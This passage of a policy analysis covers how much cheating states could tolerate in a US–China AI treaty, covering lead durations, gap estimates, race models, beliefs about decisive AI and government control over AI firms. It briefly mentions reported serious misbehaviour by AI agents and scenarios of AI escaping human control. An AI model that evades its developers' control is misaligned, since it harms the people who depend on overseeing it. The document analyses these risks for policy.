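Coe and Vaynman accept that domestic politics hinders arms control, but think it does so "only because" the transparency–security trade-off is usually severe. Without that trade-off, a state could admit as many inspectors as the other side's hawks wanted. In the example, the deal had already failed before the senator changed her mind, because the withheld records left q at 0.2, above her original limit of 0.15.

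The Threshold Test Ban supports their view, since every senator who voted accepted it once negotiators had improved the checks. SALT II supports it in part. Inspectors inside Soviet hangars could have answered some of Kupperman's questions about cruise missiles, but their access would have exposed other military secrets.

Better verification cannot win over every domestic opponent of a treaty. Inspections could not have answered Nitze's objection to Soviet throw-weight, and many opponents of the Comprehensive Test Ban wanted the United States to stay free to test its own weapons. A senator who votes against a treaty to hurt the president won't change sides because monitoring improves. Vaynman and Egel have acknowledged that domestic pressure for more transparency than compliance requires can undermine a deal. Such pressure does the most harm when transparency is dangerous, so the trade-off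 between transparency and security still matters, but the demand for excessive transparency has separate political causes.

Daley proposes a remedy for each part of the loop. To reduce the fear of spying, monitoring systems should separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected state check what they collected and kept. To make technical doubts harder to exploit, independent teams should test ways of cheating under assumptions agreed in advance, disclose their funders, and publish the range of uncertainty but not instructions for evasion. Scientists from many countries spent two decades on similar work for the Comprehensive Test Ban, and the Senate still rejected the treaty.

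If Coe and Vaynman are right, the first remedy would solve most of the problem. A device that proved compliance and revealed nothing else could persuade a senator whose real worry was Chinese cheating, though it would do little to persuade one who thought the United States should accept no limits because it could win the race.

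## How the size of a state's AI lead changes its tolerance

A senator who rejects limits because the United States could win the race is relying on the country's lead, meaning how far its best AI is ahead of its rival's. A lead raises tolerance by lowering h, because a rival that cheats has to catch up before it can do much damage. But a lead can also reduce tolerance by lowering g, because a state that is ahead may do well without a treaty.

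Since q* = g/(p · h), a lead raises tolerance only if it cuts h by a larger proportion than g. Suppose a state level with its rival has g = 1, p = 0.5 and h = 10, which gives a tolerance of 0.2. It then gains a six-month lead, which halves h to 5. If it still fears that racing will end in an accident that hurts everyone, g might fall only to 0.9, raising its tolerance to 0.36. If it thinks it can win the race safely, g might fall to 0.1, lowering its tolerance to 0.04. A leader that fears AI itself can therefore accept more cheating than one that fears only its rival.

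In September 2026, Trump objected that slowing AI would help China catch up. This objection concerns g, because it implies that the United States would lose from a deal even if China kept it. That is clearly true if only the United States slows down. If both countries slow down equally, the American lead survives, and the objection holds only if China would gain for some other reason, such as its ability to copy American methods.

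Company leaders have described a different obstacle, the difficulty of enforcing a deal, which concerns q and not the value of a deal that works. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that a deal for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

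### How long a lead lasts against a cheater

A simple calculation shows how much protection a lead gives. Call the normal pace of AI progress 1, so that a state moving at that pace makes one month of progress each month. An agreement slows both sides to a pace of r, but the cheater secretly moves at a. It gains a − r months of progress on the leader every month, so a lead of m months vanishes after

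m / (a − r)

months.

A 6-month lead lasts 24 months if the agreement allows a quarter of the normal pace (r = 0.25) and the cheater manages half the normal pace (a = 0.5). Under the same agreement, a 3-month lead lasts 4 months if the cheater progresses at the normal pace (a = 1).

Suppose the leader takes six months to detect the cheating and restart its own development. In the first case, the cheater has gained only 1.5 months by then, and the leader is still 4.5 months ahead. In the second, the cheater caught up after four months and is now 1.5 months ahead. The same speed of inspection is therefore enough to preserve the first leader's lead but not the second's.

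A stricter agreement gives the leader less time. If it stopped progress altogether (r = 0), the 24 months would fall to 12, because the honest leader would make no progress while the cheater kept advancing.

The formula also assumes that the cheater's pace is constant. A cheater will speed up if it keeps adding chips, as in Gan's example, or uses its AI to improve its methods. If a starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 each month, the six-month lead lasts about 11 months instead of 24. A cheater that stole the leader's best model could wipe out the lead in a day. The figures are therefore closer to upper limits than to forecasts.

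### How large the American lead is

Most public estimates of the gap between the United States and China compare models whose weights anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese, with the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days the downloadable models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177.

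Other measures give longer gaps. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January on its index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber skills in October. Earlier in the year, the British government's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

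These differences are large enough to change whether a leader could wait six months. The table applies the formula to each estimate, with r at 0.25:

| Estimate (2026) | Gap in months | Lead lasts if a = 0.5 | Lead lasts if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, December | 3 | 12 months | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May | 4 | 16 months | 5 months |
| AISI, cyber skills | 4–7 | 16–28 months | 5–9 months |
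| Barry, cyber skills, October | 6–7 | 24–28 months | 8–9 months |
| Amodei, most dangerous cyber skills, May | 6–12 | 24–48 months | 8–16 months |

Against a slow cheater, every estimate leaves enough time. Against a fast one, the answer depends on which estimate is right.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different skills. Chinese models trail by less on general tests than in hacking, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes a furniture-assembly test on which downloadable models were about seven months behind. The estimates also cover different periods. Raschka's figure is for a single day, while Epoch AI's May figure is an average over several months, and one strong release can shorten the gap overnight. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the newsletter Interconnects estimated that the gap had shrunk from a debated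 six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

The cyber estimates are probably more relevant to a treaty on dangerous capabilities than the general estimates are. But all the measurements are of downloadable models, and a Chinese company could have a better model that it keeps closed.

China is much further behind in computing power than in models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and projects that this will rise to 141,000 by early 2028. The site is one of China's largest, but Epoch AI estimated in November that it had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

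The two gaps can differ this much because training a good model doesn't require the largest data centre. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the Horinger site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says most of the company's 2026 models used less compute than that. A chip shortage does more to limit how many experiments a country can run and how many users it can serve.

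That shortage will probably last. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, these estimates suggest that Nvidia's output of computing power will be about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and still about 100 times in 2028.

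China has fewer chips than the United States, so it should progress more slowly if it cheats in secret. A three-month American lead may therefore last longer than it would against a rival with plenty of chips. The United States would be less constrained by chips if it cheated, which gives China a reason to want tighter checks than the United States does.

Nobody outside the companies can measure the true gap, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Suppose the released American models are three months ahead of the Chinese ones, and both countries' companies hold new models back for two months. The true gap is also three months. But if each government can see its own companies' unreleased models and only the other side's released ones, Washington will think it is five months ahead and Beijing will think it is one month behind, unless they correct for the delay.

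### The view from second place

The laggard has no lead to offset what a rival gains by cheating. In the earlier case, with a three-month lead, a cheater moving at full pace and a six-month delay, the leader ends up 1.5 months behind if the laggard cheats, while the laggard ends up 7.5 months behind if the leader cheats.

Cheating sets each victim back the same 4.5 months relative to its rival. Whether the laggard suffers more depends on how harm grows as a state falls further behind. If being slightly behind is bearable but being far behind is dangerous, the laggard has the higher h and so the lower tolerance. If all that matters is who finishes first, the leader suffers more, because it loses a first place it would otherwise have kept, while the laggard was already losing. In that case, h is highest when two states are nearly level, since a small amount of cheating by either could change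 the winner. Whether the winner would then dominate for long is disputed.

A treaty can also hurt a laggard when everyone complies. If a limit slows both sides to a quarter of their normal pace, a laggard that was three months behind will be a year behind. A complete freeze would leave it behind for as long as the treaty lasted. Without a treaty it could hope to catch up, and the recent narrowing of the gap gives China some reason for that hope, which lowers its g. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and want Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

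But a laggard that expects to lose the race could gain from a freeze, which would stop the leader from pulling further ahead. China's chip shortage supports the view that it will lose, while its progress in models supports a more hopeful view. Chinese officials who disagree about which of these matters more would disagree about g even if they trusted the United States equally.

A common ceiling would be better for the laggard than a freeze. The leader would stop at an agreed level, and the laggard could keep advancing until it reached the same level. At a quarter of the normal pace, the laggard would close a three-month gap in a year without cheating. After that, the leader would have no lead left, and any state that cheated would pull ahead immediately. The leader would therefore need to detect cheating faster in the second year than in the first.

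In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a strict ceiling that would ban all new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks, but accept it because they think a race could end in human extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government that shared their fears would have a g so large that losing a six-month lead would hardly matter.

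A state in the lead also has to consider whether falling behind makes a rival more likely to cheat. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a safe move, which advanced a player one step in a race, and an unsafe move, which advanced a player one and a half. Each unsafe move earned more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The analysis covered 338 people.

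Players chose the unsafe move more often when they were behind, and also after their opponent had chosen it. When both had just played safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This evidence is weak because the researchers looked for the pattern only after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, and the effect of position was no longer statistically significant when they left out players' first moves. Also, the risk in the game fell on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could hit everyone.

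If the pattern holds for states, it offsets much of the extra tolerance that comes with a lead. The leader with g at 0.9, p at 0.5 and h at 5 had a tolerance of 0.36. If its rival's position makes cheating more likely and raises p to 0.8, the leader's tolerance falls to about 0.23, only slightly above the 0.2 it had when the two were level.

Some laggards may be less dangerous. In the formal model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The same is true of a more capable laggard if the two sides are only moderately hostile. The United States and China hardly fit either case, since China is close behind and the two are deeply suspicious of each other.

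### What formal models of races find

The best-known model of an AI race explains why a large lead can make a treaty seem unnecessary. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Each team also has a level of enmity between 0 and 1, where 1 means that a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

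When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its level of safety is

safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. The lead here is a difference in capability, not a number of months. If enmity is 0.8, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety of only 0.25, so there is a 75 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.6, the chance falls to 25 per cent, and with a lead of 0.8 or more it disappears. A comfortable leader can afford to be careful without anyone's agreement, which removes one of its reasons to sign a treaty. A narrow leader needs the treaty far more but is less able to survive cheating.

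Tolerance may be highest for a leader with a medium-sized lead, large enough to survive some cheating but not so large that a treaty is pointless. Stafford and Trager (2022) reach a related result in *The IAEA Solution* about a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

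Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In their model of two teams with enmity at 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each knows both. Teams that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. With less enmity and a narrower range of capabilities, however, it can be safer for both teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

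In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) object that the better performer doesn't always win a research race. They add luck to the model through a measure they call decisiveness. When decisiveness is 1, a state ahead by 0.1 in performance (capability minus safety) has a 52 per cent chance of winning. Its chance rises to 65 per cent when decisiveness is 6, and to 99 per cent when it is 50.

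When the model includes luck, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities usually makes the race safer than private knowledge. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the recklessness of those that discover they are close. The reverse is true only in highly decisive races, above a decisiveness of about 6 in the plotted case. States in the model still take the fewest risks when they don't know even their own capabilities, but no government can arrange that.

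Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik to illustrate the danger of learning that a race is close. The launch led President Eisenhower to give new priority to an American satellite programme he had neglected. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons and set off no race. These cases hardly test the theory, since few of South Africa's neighbours could have built a bomb anyway.

Both models leave out treaties, so they apply to what happens if an agreement fails. Inspectors who confirm compliance would also show each side how close the other is. If the agreement then collapsed, two nearly equal states might race more recklessly than if there had been no inspections. A state with a narrow lead has the most to fear from this, so it might prefer checks that show whether a limit has been broken without revealing how good the rival's models are.

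In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, though they think the model might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can race, slow down or stop, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, they can restrain themselves without a treaty. In the pattern of restraint the paper studies, the leader gives up its lead by slowing down while the follower runs at full speed. Once they are level, both advance at the pace of safety research.

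In one of their examples, the leader starts with a small lead of 0.1 and values racing from the start at 0.345. If it slows down and the follower races on after catching up, the leader gets 0.340. If the follower cooperates instead, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader sees more than about a 17 per cent chance that the follower will cooperate. With a larger lead, the follower takes longer to catch up and the leader gives up more by slowing down. Above a lead of about 0.29, the leader does better to race forever than to slow down at once, even if it is certain that the follower will cooperate.

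The example assumes that each side sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider models that stay hidden for a fixed time before release. In that case, when the risk of disaster is intermediate, restraint lasts only if the hidden period is short enough, because a firm can use that time to build a lead before its rival responds. Prompt reporting of unreleased models would shorten that period, but the leader would also have to show its rival exactly how far ahead it was.

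## Disagreement over how decisive AI will be

A six-month lead matters a great deal if AI will soon let one country dominate all the others, but much less if AI will spread gradually through every economy, as electricity did. Governments that disagree about which will happen will also disagree about h, the harm that a rival's secret AI work could do them.

If g is 1 and p is 0.5, a state that expects AI to bring lasting dominance and sets h at 50 has a tolerance of only 0.04. A state that expects only a useful economic gain might set h at 5, which gives it a tolerance of 0.4. The first state wants checks that catch 96 per cent of attempts to cheat, while the second would accept 60 per cent.

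The sceptic may then wrongly see the believer's demand for strict checks as a pretext for spying. Suppose the sceptic initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the believer mainly wants to spy. It assumes that honest governments share its modest view of AI, so it expects only 10 per cent of them to demand such strict checks, compared with 60 per cent of spying governments. The demand raises its suspicion to 72 per cent. If the sceptic understood that the believer sincerely expects AI to be decisive, it might expect half of honest governments to demand the same checks, and its suspicion would rise only to 34 per cent.

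Even a proposal to talk can arouse suspicion. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. A request for inspectors would probably arouse more suspicion.

A sceptic can be as hard to satisfy as a believer, because it may also see little reason to limit AI. If its g is only 0.1, its tolerance falls to 0.04, the same as the believer's. The harm from exposing a few secrets to inspectors could then outweigh the treaty's whole value to it.

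### Dominance or adoption

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. In the "dominance doctrine", the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over the rest. In the "extinction doctrine", people lose control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and die out or permanently lose power. In the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much human work without overturning the military balance or ending civilisation.

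The case for dominance has three steps. First, AI systems take over AI research, so the leader's AI improves faster and its lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate. Finally, it can easily disarm its rivals, or threaten to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of this view, wrote in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". If he is right, a few months of undetected cheating could give a state dominance, and h is enormous.

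Each step can be disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. It also cites others who expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. If either objection is right, h is lower.

People who accept the dominance doctrine can still disagree about treaties. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear America would win, which implies that a deal has little value before then. *The Manhattan Trap* calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating and favours cooperation that includes China, with verification and controls on compute.

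The political scientist Jeffrey Ding is the best-known advocate of the adoption view. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change the balance of power by spreading through the whole economy, which takes decades. The country with enough trained people to put the technology to use gains most, even if it didn't invent it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States rose further because it spread new methods of machine production across its industries.

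If Ding's argument holds for AI, cheating is less harmful and harder to hide. A forbidden model in a military laboratory does little for national productivity. To gain much from it, the cheater would have to deploy it in thousands of firms, where foreigners would notice. The argument is weaker for uses that don't depend on wide adoption. A small team with one secret model could do a lot of damage through hacking, so a government could accept Ding's account of economic power and still set h high for a limit on cyber capabilities.

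### When cheating endangers the cheater

A state that fears losing control of AI has a reason to keep an agreement even if others couldn't detect its cheating. Suppose a state that secretly builds a forbidden system gains 1 if it keeps control and loses 10 if it doesn't. Even if it were certain to escape detection, it would expect to gain from cheating only if it thought the chance of losing control was below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

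Such a state might still cheat if it suspected its rival of cheating. If it sees a 20 per cent chance that whoever builds the system will lose control, cheating has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2. Complying while the rival cheats means losing 1 if the rival succeeds and 10 if the rival loses control, for an expected loss of 2.8. Assuming that a cheater would build the system first, cheating becomes the better choice once the state sees more than a 43 per cent chance that the rival is cheating. A state can therefore lower p by letting a frightened rival inspect its laboratories.

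Hostility greatly weakens this restraint. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind a rival. If the state in the example thought a rival's victory was as bad as losing control, with either counting as a loss of 10, it would cheat once it put the chance that the rival was cheating above 12 per cent.

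Fear of losing control also changes g and h for the state deciding whether to sign. An agreement that prevents a shared disaster is worth more, but a rival's secret project is more dangerous, because it could end in that disaster. The table uses invented values:

| Who fears losing control | g | p | h | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Only the state deciding | 4 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.27 |
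| Only its rival | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Both | 4 | 0.2 | 30 | 0.67 |

With these numbers, a state's own fear of losing control raises its tolerance only slightly, because g and h rise together. The rival's fear raises it more, because it makes the rival less likely to cheat. A government that wants to know how much verification it needs should therefore find out what its rival's leaders believe about losing control, as well as what its own scientists think.

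Fear does not deter a state from cheating in ways it considers safe. It might train a model slightly above an agreed cap, or trust its own engineers to control a system it would consider dangerous in foreign hands. Rendall and colleagues point out that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome.

### What Washington believes

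American leaders often talk as if they accepted the dominance doctrine. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan and wrote that it was "imperative" for America and its allies to win (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). In September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds support among both Republicans and Democrats for the view that America must not lose.

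When officials use the word "win", they could mean lasting military dominance, larger exports or a higher stock market. In November, Bessent gave a narrower reason to want a lead when he called the American one the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His argument implies that a lead is valuable, but not that it would let the leading country dominate the world.

American chip policy doesn't fit a belief that a few months could be decisive. The administration has let Nvidia sell China its H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence. Washington has repeatedly loosened export controls, which Rendall and colleagues see as a sign that it has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Officials could have other reasons for the sales, such as keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But a government that put h at 50 would be unlikely to sell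 its rival chips that could help it catch up.

The policy has recently shifted towards tighter controls. The Commerce Department's November restrictions also cover chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. American policy therefore suggests serious concern about Chinese AI, but not a settled belief that AI will decide the whole rivalry.

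Spending by American technology companies is weaker evidence of what the government believes. The companies' investors may expect superintelligence, but these investors could also profit from ordinary business software. The companies also have an interest in the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance, because they can use it to argue against regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, describes this story as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

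### What Beijing believes

Chinese policy documents mostly describe AI as a technology to spread through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which ties AI to industrial upgrading and sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026, Xi similarly praised innovations that had "empowered hundreds of trades and industries and reached millions of households" (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

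Most analysts who have studied the question conclude that Chinese leaders aren't racing to AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate written in early 2025, judges that the sceptic has the stronger case. Part of the dispute is about translation. In 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". A later article in the party's newspaper explained the term as AI that can do several tasks, not AI that can outthink people.

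Spending in that period supported the sceptic. Alibaba planned to invest about $17.5 billion a year in cloud and AI infrastructure, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024 alone. One Chinese ministry's AGI projects aimed for data centres with just 1,024 chips. A shortage of chips could explain some of the difference, but China was estimated to have added more than a million AI chips in 2024, mostly in small and often underused clusters. A government that expected AGI to decide its future would probably have put those chips in a few large clusters. Regulators also made Baidu wait months to release its chatbot in 2023, which suggests they didn't think a delay of months would be decisive.

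Later assessments are similar. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, wrote in February 2026 that Chinese and American policymakers largely agree about what is at stake in quantum computing, fusion and space, but that Beijing "seems not to care" about a race to AGI. AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that an audience member asked an expert panel why, if Xi believed what American laboratories say about AI, the American lead hadn't already done more to destabilise relations. Nobody on the panel properly answered the question.

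The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) disagrees, arguing that Beijing treats AGI and wide adoption as mutually reinforcing, and sees AGI as a source of international power as well as a tool of modernisation. The leaders of some Chinese companies are ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, for example, has said, "Our destination is AGI." But a plan with milestones as late as 2035 suggests that the government expects a long contest.

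Chinese chip purchases are ambiguous evidence of how decisive Beijing expects AI to be. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China builds up its own chip industry. A country racing to get ahead quickly would probably buy every chip it could get, so the low orders fit a longer view. But orders may also be low because Beijing fears that Washington will cut off the supply, and Bessent, as an American official, has reasons to present China as uninterested.

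All these judgements rest on indirect evidence. Beijing makes policy behind closed doors, so outsiders must rely on public statements and revised rules, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes. A secret Chinese programme to build superintelligence would not appear in the AI Plus plan.

Chinese leaders have been more explicit than Trump about loss of control. In July 2026 Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for keeping AI "always under human control". The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements going back to 2017, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, so it had reason to choose encouraging examples. Xi's words also fit his government's long-standing wish to control information and companies. They are some reason to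 lower p, but a leader can give such a speech without changing policy.

### The term "superintelligence"

The White House announced in September that the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or "SI". According to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump wanted the change because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The new name is therefore weak evidence that both governments expect machines to surpass people soon.

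China did not clearly adopt the term "superintelligence". A foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing "respects" the American choice of term (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026). China's own list of summit outcomes still refers to an "artificial intelligence dialogue" (Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法*, 2026). Trump said he and Xi discussed superintelligence again in Shenzhen in November, but they did not go into a definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

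The agreed name is therefore almost no evidence of what either government believes. It could also cause trouble in a treaty, because a ban on developing "super intelligence" would cover only future systems if the term had its technical meaning, but every chatbot if it had the White House's meaning. Negotiators would need to define the limit by something inspectors can measure, such as compute or test results.

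### Other governments

Many other governments seem to care most about getting access to AI. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding signatories included no major Western democracy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes it as an effort to build infrastructure and skills in the Global South. A country that can't build its own models and expects to use foreign ones may gain little from a cap on training and may fear losing access to useful technology. Joining the organization is weak evidence of a shared belief, though, since a government could sign for Chinese investment or goodwill.

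In 2023 the United States, China and more than two dozen others also endorsed the idea of shared danger by signing the Bletchley Declaration, which described many AI risks as "inherently international". The declaration set no limits on AI, so a government could sign it whatever it thought of superintelligence.

### Are beliefs converging?

There are some signs that American and Chinese views are converging. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) wrote in July that each country views AI as critical to the contest for supremacy and that their race is accelerating. In October, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear determined to reach superintelligence first. Both could be right if Beijing expects to win supremacy mainly by adopting AI.

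China's treatment of its best models may be a better guide than speeches to how decisive it expects AI to be. According to Asia Society, Chinese laboratories reported no official pressure to stop publishing their models' weights, but other reports suggested that Beijing was considering export limits on the most advanced ones. Imposing them would suggest that Beijing had begun to see those models as strategic assets. ChinaTalk said another sign would be the government or major investors rapidly centralising resources while changing their tone in public.

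The incidents of 2026 probably strengthened existing worries about losing control of AI more than they created new ones. Chinese officials had warned about this risk since at least 2023. Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails in September, after OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute had reported serious misbehaviour by AI agents.

Different events would raise or lower tolerance. If one country used AI to disable another's air defences overnight, sceptical governments would raise h and demand stricter checks. A serious accident with an AI that escaped its developers would also raise h, but it would make an agreement more valuable and could make cheating look more dangerous to the cheater. The effect would depend on who had the accident, since Beijing could blame an American one on careless American companies and go on trusting its own.

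Evidence that builds up slowly could matter as much. The dominance doctrine predicts that the leader will pull away as AI takes over AI research. So far Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, which counts somewhat against the doctrine, although its believers can reply that the decisive stage hasn't begun. If a leader automated most of its research and still hadn't pulled away after several years, they would find that much harder to explain.

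Governments can also learn about each other's beliefs by talking. Sheehan argues that technical discussions often show whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if neither trusts the other's promises. If Chinese officials could explain in detail how they test whether a model evades human control, and what they do when a model fails the test, an American government would have a better reason to lower p than any speech by Xi could give it.

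## Government control over AI firms and the value of a national pledge

Even if American officials believed that China's leaders feared losing control of AI, they would still have to ask whether those leaders could make DeepSeek or Alibaba keep a promise. Governments sign treaties, but private companies train most of the best models and may have their own reasons to cheat.

### Two doubts about a pledge

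When a government has weak control over its AI firms, there is doubt about whether it can make them comply with its pledge to limit AI. Strong control removes most of that doubt but raises another, that the government may choose to help its firms hide violations, since its power to stop a laboratory's work also lets it order the work to continue in secret.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that under weak government control a firm has a 20 per cent chance of cheating on its own, and the government has a 5 per cent chance of organising the cheating. Under strong control, the chances are 2 per cent and 20 per cent. Outsiders miss 30 per cent of cheating by firms acting alone, because the firm's own government is also looking for it, and 70 per cent of cheating that a government helps to conceal. If the two kinds never happen together, cheating is slightly more likely under weak control (25 per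 cent against 22), but undetected cheating is more likely under strong control (about 15 per cent against 10). In terms of the bookkeeping rule, strong control has lowered p and raised q.

How open the country is determines whether outsiders can tell these situations apart:

| | Open to outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong control** | Japan's nuclear power companies: regulators can enforce a pledge and international inspectors can check it | Biopreparat: the Soviet state ran the biological weapons programme and hid it |
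| **Weak control** | American AI chips: smugglers get round the rules, but courts and reporters expose them | Chinese exporters of missile parts, if they acted without Beijing's approval |

American officials who thought Beijing tolerated the missile sales would move the exporters up one cell. The difference matters because a government that lacks control over its firms may welcome help with enforcement, while one acting in bad faith would use that help to learn what its rival can detect.

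### What Washington can make its firms do

An American president's promise doesn't automatically bind anyone else in the country. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, and Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas without an act of Congress. A cap on AI training would probably also need an act of Congress before anyone could enforce it against a company.

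The president already has some powers over AI companies. Export controls are the strongest, but they govern who may receive American technology, not what American companies train at home. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders first and demand information from industry. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a foreign government would notice that the duty lasted less than fifteen months. Federal agencies can also refuse to buy from a company that breaks a limit, although this would hurt a military contractor more than a company that earns most of its money from ordinary subscribers.

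Courts can stop a president who goes further. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and the companies got their mills back.

U.S. states have passed some of the most specific rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting. Neither law limits how large a model a company may train. The federal government also can't promise a rival country the help of state officials, because it doesn't command them.

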